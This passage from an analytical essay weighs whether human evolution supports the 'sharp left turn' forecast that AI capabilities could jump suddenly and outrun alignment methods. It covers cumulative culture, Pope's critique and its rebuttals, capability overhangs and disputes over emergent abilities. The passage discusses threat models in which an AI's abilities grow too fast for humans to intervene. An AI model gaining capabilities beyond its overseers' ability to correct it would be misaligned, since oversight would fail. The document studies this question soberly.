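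The tests may also miss many of the important cognitive differences between species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* extends the comparison to birds. If monkeys and chimpanzees get similar scores, similar scores for chimpanzees and children are weak evidence that chimpanzees reason as well as children.

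Age is another problem, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were only two. A difference in reasoning that appears in humans at six or sixteen would not have shown up. Testing older children would not settle the matter, because they would have had more schooling as well as more mature brains. There are already signs that children are more flexible than chimpanzees. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* reports that they are better at giving up a learned solution when a more efficient one is available, but also notes that few of the children in such research live outside Western industrialised societies.

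The experiment is still evidence that human toddlers are not ahead of apes in everything, and it favours the cultural explanation because the largest gap was in copying. It does not show that adult humans would reason no better than chimpanzees if nobody had taught them anything.

### Reasoning, language or culture

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the biologist Peter Richerson attribute human success mostly to cumulative culture. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes it as a ratchet, in which people keep earlier improvements and build on them until they have something no individual could have invented. Henrich's examples in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) include European explorers stranded in places where local people lived comfortably. Ice trapped John Franklin's ships in the Canadian Arctic in the 1840s, and all his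 men died in a region where Inuit had raised families for generations. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the Inuit, but they had not learned how to hunt seals through the ice or make the right clothes.

A small improvement in copying can greatly increase the number of techniques a culture holds. Suppose that each generation invents 3 new techniques and passes on a fraction f of those it knows. The stock grows until losses equal inventions, at 3/(1 − f). If half of the techniques survive each handover, the stock levels off at 6. At 90% it reaches 30, and at 99% it reaches 300, with no change in the rate of invention. A modest biological change that made children better imitators could produce a very large difference in technology, although the larger stock would take about a hundred generations to build up.

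The cultural explanation is therefore compatible with Soares's claim that a small change in the brain had huge consequences, unless he means that each person became much better at solving unfamiliar problems alone.

Language could improve both copying and reasoning. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses experiments in which present-day people try to learn ancient crafts. Many tools from roughly 750,000 to 125,000 years ago would be difficult or impossible to master alone or by simple observation, and hafting is especially hard. This suggests some kind of teaching, but a patient teacher can do a lot with gestures, without speech. Speech leaves no fossils, so a supporter of the language explanation can place its origin at almost any date that suits the argument. The toddlers' results support this explanation only slightly, because after a year of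 talking they understood other people well but were still no better than chimpanzees at physical problems.

The argument that humans evolved better individual reasoning starts with chimpanzees that psychologists raised in human homes. They were surrounded by human culture, but none learned to hold a conversation or do algebra, so some difference in the brain must let humans absorb what others know. Much of learning also involves reasoning, since a pupil has to work out which parts of a demonstration matter. However, Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of the cognitive skills that set humans apart.

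The two explanations may partly describe one process. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. All the animals lived in zoos under similar conditions, and the Sumatran ones were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that a species that learns from others also evolves better ways of learning alone. However, the study compared only two species, so some other difference between them could explain the result.

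### Cumulative culture in other animals

Many researchers long thought that only humans had cumulative culture. Several recent findings make this hard to defend unless cumulative culture is defined narrowly. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* describes a herd of bighorn sheep that had lived in one area for over 200 years. They migrated twice as efficiently as a population that had been there for at most 35 years, apparently because generations of sheep had found better routes and taught them to others by example. *Complex foraging behaviours in wild birds emerge from social learning* mentions that the routes of cranes similarly became straighter over the generations.

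*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* addresses a stricter requirement, that the skill be too difficult for an individual to invent. Researchers trained some bees to open a puzzle box in two steps, the first of which brought no reward. Bees without a trained companion never worked out how to open it, but some with one learned both steps. People designed the box and taught the first bees, so the experiment shows that bees can learn such a skill socially, but not that they would build one up over generations.

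The evidence from chimpanzees is harder to judge. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* presents Boesch's argument, based on more than 30 years of studies in the wild, that some chimpanzee techniques for cracking nuts and extracting honey built on earlier ones, though nobody observed this happening. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) display limited behavioural flexibility* warns that the techniques might be separate inventions, some of them simple enough for one animal to make alone. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* found that young children can likewise invent many of the tool uses of wild apes without help.

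Whether humans are unique in having cumulative culture depends on the definition, and *Efficiency fosters cumulative culture across species* objects that researchers have repeatedly redefined the term over three decades. The sheep qualify if gradual improvement is enough. The bees qualify if the skill must be one that an individual could not have invented. Nobody has shown an animal tradition that meets both conditions and also keeps spreading into new kinds of activity. A migration route can hardly improve once it suits the landscape, and sheep have not applied what they learned about finding routes to other activities.

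These findings weaken any explanation that rests on social learning alone, because animals with much smaller brains also learn socially to some extent. They also suggest that the human ability developed from something older instead of appearing all at once. The rise could still have been steep, since in the example with copied techniques, the stock of techniques grows tenfold as copying improves from 90% to 99%.

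### How much one case can support

Six million years is less than 0.2% of the time since life began, so the human change was fast by evolutionary standards, but it still took about 240,000 generations, assuming 25 years per generation. To go from 28 billion neurons to 86 billion in that time, the number had to grow by an average of only about five parts in a million per generation, too little for any parent to notice. Science and industry changed the world within a few lifetimes, but brain size had stopped rising long before then.

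The gap between living humans and chimpanzees makes the change look more abrupt than it was, because all the species in between have died out. If *Homo erectus*, with its 62 billion neurons and seven-step tools, were still alive, people might well describe human intelligence as the result of a gradual increase. Comparing humans with chimpanzees shows how large the increase was, but not whether it was gradual or sudden.

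Neanderthals are the nearest thing to a second trial. Their brains were within the modern size range, although *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* says that they evolved their high ratio of brain to body separately. They never farmed or built a city, but neither had *Homo sapiens* when Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Nobody can say what Neanderthals would have done with more time, so their record doesn't show whether a large brain is enough.

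With only one history to study, we also cannot separate the effects of causes that changed together. Brains, cooking, teaching and probably language all developed in the same lineage, and we have no other lineage from the same period with large brains but poor teaching, or good teaching but small brains, for comparison. Quintin Pope's argument that AI will see no such jump depends on culture having caused most of the human one, which is consistent with the evidence but not established by it.

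Humans prove that brains shaped by foraging can learn rocket science, but they do not show how often a process like natural selection produces general intelligence, or whether most learners of comparable power would generalize as widely. Only a species with general intelligence could ask how often it evolves, so the question would always come from a planet where it had evolved, however rare such planets were.

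## Whether the evolution analogy carries over to AI training

Human history can support a forecast about AI only if AI training resembles evolution in whatever way caused the human jump in capabilities. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that AI training does not resemble evolution in that way.

The usual analogy treats evolution as an outer optimizer, meaning a process that selects or trains learners, and the brain as an inner optimizer, a learner that then improves by itself. Humans acquired abilities much faster than evolution could have built them in. In AI, gradient descent would be the outer optimizer, and something inside the trained network might outrun it in the same way. Pope's objection has six steps:

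1. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies. Only changes in genes accumulate.
2. A brain learns far faster than evolution does.
3. Humans began to pass on part of what they had learned through culture, so the fast kind of learning began to accumulate too.
4. This is enough to explain the human jump, without any sudden improvement in brains.
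5. AI training wastes nothing comparable.
6. The human jump is therefore no evidence that AI will make one.

Pope illustrates the last step with an imaginary car company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing about their own fuel tanks from these explosions. Pope thinks evolution was wasteful in an equally peculiar way, and that forecasters should stop citing it, even as an illustration.

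### How much faster culture is than genes

Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which he considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years. This gives about 1.2 billion updates per person. Evolution makes one update per generation, through some individuals leaving more offspring than others. If only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns permanently enters the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

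The ratio is uTf/v, where u is the number of brain updates per second, T is the number of seconds in a generation, f is the fraction of learning that enters the culture, and v is the number of brain updates that one evolutionary update is worth. Pope sets v to 1, although he thinks a brain update is probably worth more than an evolutionary one. The first row below uses his numbers, and the others use more pessimistic ones.

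| Brain updates | Fraction passed on | Brain updates worth one evolutionary update | Speed of culture relative to genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per second | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 126,000 |
| 1 per minute | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1,050 |
| 2 per second | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 126 |
| 2 per second | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 126 |
| 1 per minute | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 0.01 |

Culture still comes out much faster than genes if one guess is wrong by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, but not if all of them are badly wrong in the same direction. Nobody has measured f or v, so the figure of 100,000 is only an illustration. Its exact value doesn't matter much, because everyone in this debate agrees that culture has changed human abilities faster than genes have.

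The timing is harder to explain. At Pope's rate, one generation of culture would achieve as much as 2.5 million years of genetic evolution. Yet early toolmakers kept making very simple stone tools for about one and a half million years. Either they passed on much less than one part in 10,000, or each generation's additions only replaced what it had forgotten. Something must have changed later to make culture accumulate, but the calculation does not show what.

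### What AI training throws away

Pope argues that for an AI developer to repeat the human jump in capabilities for the same reasons, they would have to build an inner optimizer whose training objective left out human values, give it about a billion times as much optimizing power as the outer one, and then never interfere with it. The developer would spend almost the whole budget on learners, delete them soon afterwards, and keep only a slight adjustment to the design of the next ones. He thinks no sensible developer would do this, even one who cared only about capabilities.

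Researchers have tried milder versions of evolution's setup. Pope cites model-agnostic meta-learning, in which the inner learning process used 10 to 40 times as much compute as the outer one. Later researchers removed nearly all of the inner process and got about the same performance. Large companies mostly use small models to choose training settings and then train one big model. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute.

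When a company trains a new model from scratch, the compute used to train the old one doesn't carry over. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times as much compute as the last, so reusing the old models' compute would add little. If each model uses r times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used 1/(r − 1) times as much as the newest. Reusing all of it perfectly would add 11% if r = 10 and 33% if r = 4. By contrast, each human generation learns about as much as the last, so if a thousand generations passed nothing on, they would have lost about a thousand times what the living generation knows.

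Pope was less successful with another estimate, doubting that OpenAI used as much compute in total to tune GPT-4's design and training as it did for the final training run. There are no public figures for GPT-4, but for later models the final runs are a small part of total R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate their share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax in slightly later periods. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released.

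This does not make the analogy with evolution hold. If OpenAI had spent its entire research computing budget on final runs, those runs would have been about ten times as large. That is a valuable gain, but it is ten thousand times smaller than Pope's factor of 100,000. OpenAI also kept what it learned from the experiments, since its researchers remembered the results and used them in the next model.

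### Two routes to fast progress

Pope does not rule out very fast progress in AI. He describes two ways it could happen:

- **AI doing AI research.** Better AI systems would help to build still better ones. Progress might speed up noticeably around the time when AI contributed more to the research than people did.
- **AI seeking out its own training data.** A system that wanted to get better at bioengineering, for instance, might run and analyse experiments much faster than human scientists do.

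He thinks the first route is quite unlike the human case, because people made cultural progress without being able to redesign their brains. The second is closer to it, because human culture also improved what each generation learned from.

Pope expects either route to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly release a learning process several orders of magnitude faster than the existing one. Researchers can also study both routes in current systems. He expects the gains to be less general too. He argues that people became capable in so many fields because science and the rest of culture kept adding knowledge about new fields, and that knowledge became training data for the next generation. An AI would likewise need new data from each field it entered.

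The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not reassured. If AI systems became as good as human researchers, companies could run many fast copies of them, and he saw no reason this could not speed up research by orders of magnitude. He would count a transition to superintelligence within a few years as sharp, because farming societies lasted for millennia and industrial ones for centuries. Pope answered that a sharp left turn requires a sudden gain in generality and the failure of existing alignment methods, as well as fast progress.

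A simple model illustrates how abrupt the first route could be. Suppose research consists of tasks that researchers must do one after another, and that AI does its share of them instantly. If AI does half, research goes twice as fast; at 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, when AI takes over the last few tasks. Some of those may involve waiting for an experiment to finish, which more intelligence can't make instant. The model supports Mowshowitz's view that a large speed-up is possible, but also Pope's view that it need not come all at once or approach a factor of 100,000.

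Mowshowitz also questioned the claim about generality. He argued that people gained their abilities one at a time, each helping them past the obstacle to the next, until their abilities together were very general. Since culture did this for humans, he saw no reason why AI systems that improved their own data could not become general in the same way. This is a good argument that AI could eventually become very general, but it does not show that this would happen suddenly, since people took tens of thousands of years to collect their abilities. Nor does it contradict Pope, who denies only that AI would master many fields at once without data from those fields.

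### Whether explaining the human case makes it irrelevant

Mowshowitz mainly objected to Pope's reasoning, arguing that people rarely discard a historical comparison just because they understand its causes and can point to a difference. He asked readers to imagine that civilization had developed over millions of years, with slow and steady gains. Learning this would surely make people less worried about a sudden jump in AI, he argued, so the fast development that actually happened must be evidence for such a jump.

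Pope answered that the slow history is close to impossible. So much learning was being lost in each generation that a jump was bound to follow once people could pass on enough of it. The jump was almost certain whether or not learning systems in general tend to jump, so it cannot help us decide whether they do.

Some invented probabilities show how much depends on the word "almost". Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that learning systems have a general tendency to jump, and that this tendency would have made the human jump certain. Let p be the chance that the waste alone would have caused the jump. If p is 100%, the human jump leaves the estimate at 20%. If p is 50%, the estimate should rise to 33%, and if p is 10%, to 71%. Pope puts p near 100% and thinks Soares's argument works only if p is near zero.

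It is hard to be as confident as Pope about this. Animals with brains had been losing what they learned for hundreds of millions of years, but only one lineage made the jump, so wasted learning was not enough by itself to cause it. Pope later agreed that it may have been only one of several necessary conditions. If so, the human case is some evidence for a general tendency toward such jumps, because another condition might have been a kind of reasoning that AI could also acquire.

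Pope's practical conclusion holds up better against this than the claim in his title does. If the human jump needed an enormous stock of wasted learning, and AI developers have no such stock, AI will not jump for that particular reason. Mowshowitz objected that Pope's three conditions for a repeat were too strict, because an inner optimizer might cause trouble without being a billion times more powerful than the outer one. Pope replied that his conditions were for repeating the human mechanism, not for every possible sharp left turn. That is a fair reply, but it means the essay rebuts only one argument for a sharp left turn.

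### Whether wasted learning explains the human case

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, rejected the account of evolution itself, calling it something between "speculative" and "wrong". Animals pass on a lot without genes, by teaching their young, giving them useful microbes, affecting them through conditions in the womb and leaving them altered surroundings, such as a beaver's dam. Kulveit also pointed to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another do it. They make up about 10% of the neurons in certain areas of the monkey cortex, and he thought they could support a lot of imitation.

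This makes Pope's explanation puzzling. If passing on more learning was so valuable and monkeys already had what it required, it should have evolved long before humans. Kulveit suspects that something else changed first and made it worth learning more from others. It might have been language, fire, easier cooperation, or culture itself, once ideas began to spread and compete as genes do.

He made the point with a fantasy world in which anyone who repeats a particular string of 128 bits can cast a spell that greatly improves their chances of survival. Parents there could always have taught their children 128 bits, so the jump depends on somebody finding the right string and not on how much parents can pass on. If the human jump was like this, nobody could tell whether a jump was coming by measuring the waste in AI training.

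Pope replied that the other channels for passing information between generations already carry as much as they can. A beaver's dam gives each generation the same head start, he argued, so it raises ability by a fixed amount and doesn't make it keep growing from one generation to the next. Only human culture could carry more in each generation than in the one before. Kulveit answered that mirror neurons could probably carry much more than they do, and that animals stop at the point where the benefits of further learning no longer outweigh the drawbacks.

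The experiments with apes and toddlers support Pope on one point. The chimpanzees rarely solved a problem after a demonstration, while the children usually did, so mirror neurons do not make chimpanzees good at copying people. But the experiments compare living species, and the difference between them may be a result of the human jump rather than its cause. Once culture mattered, evolution would have favoured children who copied well. Kulveit's analogy is that the differences between chihuahuas and wolves do not show what started the domestication of dogs.

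A commenter objected that none of Kulveit's animal channels can carry general knowledge about the world without symbolic language. Kulveit thought this helped his case, because language might have arrived quite suddenly. He compared its arrival to connecting modems to old telephone lines, which lets the same wires carry much more information. Speech leaves no fossils, so the comparison shows only that language could have started suddenly.

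Another difficulty, raised in a comment under Pope's essay, is that human progress seems to have sped up at least twice, once when humans became far more capable than their relatives and again after the invention of farming. Passing on knowledge for the first time can explain only one of these. Pope could reply that farming supported more people, who had more ideas and lost fewer of them, so the same process ran faster. But then the second acceleration happened without any new stock of wasted brainpower, and his argument is supposed to make that kind of acceleration unlikely in AI.

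Kulveit's criticism weakens the fourth step of Pope's argument, because if the cause of the human jump is unknown, nobody can be sure that AI development lacks it. The criticism does not establish that AI capabilities will jump, and Kulveit is himself sceptical of drawing strong conclusions from human evolution in either direction.

### Whether AI could still get a boost from culture

Another reader accepted Pope's account of humans but not his conclusion about AI. Language models have read much of what people have written, but reading a physics textbook is not the same as understanding it. The reader suspects that all this text suddenly becomes much more useful once a model's understanding passes some threshold. Such a model could tell good sources from bad ones, decide what to study next and build one insight on another without accumulating errors. It would also have thousands of years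 of culture to draw on, whereas early humans had almost none when they reached this point. Until then, the text would be a capability overhang, meaning an ability or resource that goes unused because one piece is missing.

The reader imagines uploading copies of himself to a computer, where they could study the internet for a thousand years without ageing. Copies made when he was 12 would probably produce nothing of value. Copies made at 19 might also fail, but they might be mature enough to plan their studies and divide the work sensibly, which would give them some chance of producing something extremely useful. A modest difference in the starting mind could therefore change the result enormously.

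This is a better candidate for an overhang than anything Pope considers, because it concerns how well a learner uses its data rather than how much compute it has. Pope himself points out that brains need far less data than GPT-4 did, which implies that much more data-efficient ways of learning exist. If a company found one, its models could suddenly learn more from the text it already had.

The threshold is still a guess, however. One person replied that people of moderate intelligence already understand scientific reasoning and use it well, so merely understanding it does not seem to give anyone dramatic new powers. They also noted that companies can use today's models to select or write training data for the next ones. Each model would then exploit some of the overhang, leaving less for a later model to exploit all at once. The boost from culture would be spread over several generations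 of models, unless one of them found much better uses for the text than its predecessors had.

### What deployed models forget

Kulveit thinks Pope overlooked one way that AI also loses what it learns. A language model usually starts each conversation without what it worked out in the last one. Millions of copies could spend a day solving problems and lose almost all of the solutions, much as animals lose what they learned when they die.

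One way to estimate this loss is to compare the compute that companies use for inference (running trained models) to serve users with the compute they use to develop models. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, and used a larger share for R&D in 2024.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives more recent figures, for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure:

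| Use of compute | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | At most 27% |
| Free access (estimate) | At most $0.64 billion | At most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate) | At least $5.93 billion | At least 66% |

If these companies could have moved all their inference spending to training, OpenAI's development budget in 2025 would have doubled, and Anthropic's in early 2026 would have grown by about half. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so a doubling equals about six months of growth at that rate.

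The loss looks larger when compared with the final training runs alone. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI, nearly four times what Denain and Wu estimate it spent on final runs. Even if OpenAI had put all its compute for that year into final runs, including what it used for research and inference, those runs would have been only about 14 times as large. By this measure, forgetful models waste learning as Pope's animals did, but on a far smaller scale.

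Anthropic's figures don't divide cleanly, because the category of training, research and internal use includes its own staff's use of Claude. Some model outputs are also used in training. Pope noted in 2023 that training models on the outputs of other models was becoming popular, and Denain and Wu count producing synthetic data as a regular part of research and development.

Dollars may also be a poor measure of what the models forget. A thousand copies that fix the same fault have learned one thing between them, however much compute they used. One customer's correction might cost a fraction of a cent to process but contain a fact that appears nowhere in the training data, so remembering it could be worth far more than its cost suggests. Pope's calculation for humans has the same weakness, because it counts updates in the brain whether or not they taught anyone something new.

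The learners also differ. An animal's brain learned much faster than evolution, so saving what it learned was bound to help a great deal. A deployed model learns only from its context, and the gradient descent that built it is already a powerful learner. Saving what deployed models learn would help most if they became much better at learning during deployment, or if they learned things that no training set contains. Given the spending figures, recovering wasted compute is unlikely to produce a jump as large as the human one by itself, but the figures don't measure how much new knowledge the models would accumulate.

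### A designer in place of evolution

Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he therefore proposes a different analogy. Training by gradient descent, which is usually compared to evolution, corresponds to a brain learning from experience over a lifetime, and the trained model corresponds to an adult. The genome corresponds to the code that programmers write for training the model. Evolution corresponds at most to an automatic search for a few good settings before training begins.

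He then tells a story about Ev, an imaginary demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago. She gives them a brain with a powerful way of learning and a set of innate drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain. She tests small groups in Africa, makes some adjustments and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds cities, video games and hormonal contraception. Her design included none of the skills needed to make these things, and it has not changed since she left.

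Byrnes supposes that Ev has done this many times with other species, such as wasps, and always checks on them after about 5,000 generations, which he asks readers to assume is too short for much evolution. If a species surprises her, it is usually because something outside it has changed, like the climate. Occasionally the species has changed its own surroundings, for example by digging holes that alter the soil over many generations. No other species has surprised her as much as humans, who keep creating new situations for themselves by inventing things.

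Byrnes uses the story to answer Pope. If the human jump had been a single step from no science to some science, little that came later should surprise Ev. But he is confident that another 100,000 years would shock her even more, because people are still generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. The jump gave humans this ongoing process, and he thinks a future AI could acquire all of it.

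Pope can accept most of this. In his account, culture permanently sped up human progress, so he would also expect the next 100,000 years to be eventful. He and Byrnes disagree about whether AI has already made the corresponding change. Pope thinks it has, because training accumulates knowledge efficiently and models can learn from everything people have written. Byrnes thinks it had not as of January 2025, because models could not yet judge new ideas and build on them without human help.

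In a separate exchange, Byrnes tried to show that the AI industry as a whole meets Pope's three conditions. He argued that companies copy whichever methods do best, which makes the industry a slow outer optimizer, and that each training run is an inner optimizer with vastly more power. Pope answered that no company was going to have 100,000 times as much compute as the one before it. Byrnes objected that a better algorithm could make a training run much better than earlier runs without such an increase in compute. Pope agreed that sudden gains from sources like this were more likely, and said his essay was about the evidence from evolution.

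The Ev story keeps the part of the original analogy that impressed Soares, which is that a learning system with a fixed design can go far beyond anything its designer tested, given enough time and the ability to build on its own discoveries. The story also avoids Pope's main objection, because it doesn't depend on one optimizer being faster than another.

Byrnes's mapping, in which the nearest human equivalent of a training run is a childhood, removes the reason for expecting gradient descent by itself to suddenly produce a learner that outruns it. Children become capable over many years. Ev finds the change abrupt only because she was away for 100,000 years, whereas the people living through it mostly saw small improvements. AI developers will be watching much more closely than she did, though thousands of fast AI copies could invent a great deal between inspections.

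The story also gives little evidence about how likely such a system is. Only one of the countless species Ev left alone went on to build cities. AI developers may succeed sooner because they are trying to build a system that can make its own discoveries, while Ev only wanted her creatures to survive and have offspring.

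## How sudden and how broad the change would have to be

To AI developers, who check on their systems far more often than Byrnes's demigod checked on humanity, "sudden" can mean three different things:

- **Within one training run.** A network can hardly do a task at one checkpoint and does it well soon afterwards, as in grokking.
- **Between successive models.** A company's new model can do far more than the one before it, however smoothly it improved during its own training.
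- **Too quick for institutions.** Abilities grow without any jump, but faster than companies and governments can respond.

A change can be sudden in one of these senses and not in the others. A network's abilities might jump halfway through training, and its developers might then test the network for a year before anyone used it. Or an ability might double every six months along a smooth curve, growing 64-fold in the three years it took to pass a new law.

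Krakovna and her colleagues used the term "discrete phase transition" (claim 1b) to mean a jump during training or between models. Their claim that humans cannot intervene (claim 3) requires only that the change be too quick for the people who would have to respond.

### One missing skill

Krakovna and her colleagues also explained how steady improvement could end in a jump. Many of a system's skills could improve continuously while its performance in many domains still depends on one skill it lacks. The improved skills are a capability overhang until the system gains the missing one, and then they all become useful at once.

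One of their candidates for the missing skill is situational awareness, meaning a system's understanding of what it is, how its developers train it and where it is running. A system that already plans well might plan much better once it could take these facts into account. Another candidate is a more effective way to learn from low-quality data. A third possibility is that the system already has the skills it needs and only requires an input that brings them out, just as a few worked examples in a prompt can get a language model to do a task that seemed beyond it.

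Something like this has happened on a small scale. Google's PaLM models scored 50% on a logic puzzle called Web of Lies, the same as guessing, whatever their size. A commenter on the Alignment Forum noted that when a prompt led the models to reason step by step, without any further training, scores rose with model size from about 45% to nearly 100%.

A single weak skill could hold a system back on many tasks. Suppose a task needs ten independent skills and fails if any one of them fails. If nine of the skills work 95% of the time and the tenth works 10% of the time, the system succeeds about 6% of the time (0.95⁹ × 0.10). If the tenth skill rises to 90% and nothing else changes, the system succeeds about 57% of the time. It also becomes nine times as likely to succeed at all other tasks that need the tenth skill, whatever their subject.

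However, the gain is spread over the time the missing skill takes to develop. Each ten-point rise in the tenth skill adds about six points to the task's success rate, so if the skill takes two years to go from 10% to 90%, the gain in the success rate is spread over those two years. A missing skill can therefore explain why gains in many domains would arrive together (claim 1a), but not why they would arrive suddenly.

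A steep rise can come from many skills improving at once. If a task requires ten independent skills, and the reliability of each goes from 70% to 80% to 90%, the success rate on the task goes from 3% to 11% to 35%.

Item 15 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* predicts that capability gains will be fast and may break many of the assumptions behind alignment at about the same time. Krakovna and her colleagues took from it the argument that gains from intelligence are highly correlated. The example with ten skills shows that such a correlation does not require a core of general intelligence, because one ordinary skill shared by many tasks would be enough.

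Real skills are less separate than the example assumes, and a system can often replace one with another. A language model that is bad at long multiplication can run a calculator program. If the system in the example had a workaround for its missing skill that worked 40% of the time, it would already succeed in 25% of its attempts, and learning the skill would only slightly more than double that rate.

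Developers also work on bottlenecks they know about. When the tenth skill is at 10% and the other nine are at 95%, raising the tenth by one percentage point adds 9.5 times as much to the success rate as raising any of the others by a point. A company would normally start on the tenth skill long before the others reached 95%, so the overhang would never get so large.

This assumes that developers can tell what is missing. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes one narrow test on which GPT-3's developers apparently could not. The test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the cause was its design or training objective, and suggested building a model of similar size that could read text in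 both directions. Google later got above chance by scaling the same general design up to 540 billion weights in PaLM, without making that change.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The Word in Context result is one of dozens that Wei and colleagues collected. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores typically stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climb well above it. On a simple arithmetic test, for example, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA until 68 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

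Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers scored the answers. If a model has a chance p of getting each digit of a sum right, and the digits are independent, its chance of getting all L digits right is p^L. For an answer with five digits, this gives:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
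|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls by one at every step, while the share of fully correct answers starts near zero and then rises sharply. A short test makes the rise look even more sudden, because a model that gets 0.2% of sums right will probably get none right out of a hundred.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the improvement looked smooth, and a larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined the abilities others had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exactly correct answer, and the other only if the model puts the highest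 probability on the correct option. When they rescored the LaMDA models with a rule that also accounts for how much probability the model gave each option, the jumps disappeared.

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether scoring could explain the jumps, but thought it was at best an incomplete explanation because some jumps occurred on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too, since a model gets no credit until it gives the correct option the highest probability.

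This matters more for prediction than for danger. An engineer can't use a sum with one wrong digit, and a plan to break into a bank fails if only nine of its ten steps work. Where only complete success has any effect, people will experience a jump in complete successes as sudden, even if someone who measured the separate steps could have predicted it.

In 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) think Schaeffer and colleagues claimed too much. They point out that counting wrong digits is a strange way to judge arithmetic. If a model adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also note that scores on a few tests, including French–English translation, jumped even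 when the scoring gave partial credit.

Later experiments also found abrupt changes that remained when the metric was changed. Du and colleagues trained models of three sizes and found that scores on some tests stayed near chance until the training loss fell below a certain value, which was roughly the same for all three sizes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their proposal to define emergence by this loss threshold instead of by size. If this pattern held generally, developers could find the threshold with a small model and know roughly when a large one would cross it. But Berti and colleagues also cite work in which two models predicted text equally well but had very different abilities.

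Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the data, the model memorized almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Above that share, it learned them. The transition was sharp even when measured by the loss, which has no pass-or-fail threshold.

By contrast, Sun and Wang compared the scores of 5,755 publicly available models on twelve tests and found no sharp transition on any of them. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues, published in 2026, suggests how both sets of results could be correct. They trained between 200 and 250 small transformers at each size, changing only the random starting weights. Around the size at which an ability appeared, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose smoothly.

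Suppose a successful training run scores 80% and a failed one 10%, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score climbs steadily from 17% to 73%. A company that trains one model of each size will see something like 10%, 10%, 10%, 80% and 80%. Large runs are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times to find the average, so a jump between models could surprise the company even though the odds of success had changed gradually.

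All of this concerns one ability at a time, but the sharp left turn claim, at least with its optional claim 1a, requires many abilities to appear together. Wei and colleagues' list gives mixed evidence on whether they do. The abilities that models showed after seeing a few examples in the prompt appeared at anywhere from about 10²² to more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations of training, a nearly 200-fold range. Simple addition came early and Word in Context came last, so these abilities seem to have appeared separately.

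Step-by-step reasoning is the closest thing on the list to a missing skill that many tasks share. In three families of models, it began to help at between 1.3 and 3.1 × 10²³ operations with mathematical word problems, problems in several languages, and yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning. The gains may look closer together than they were, because each family came in only a few sizes.

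### Whether anyone would see it coming

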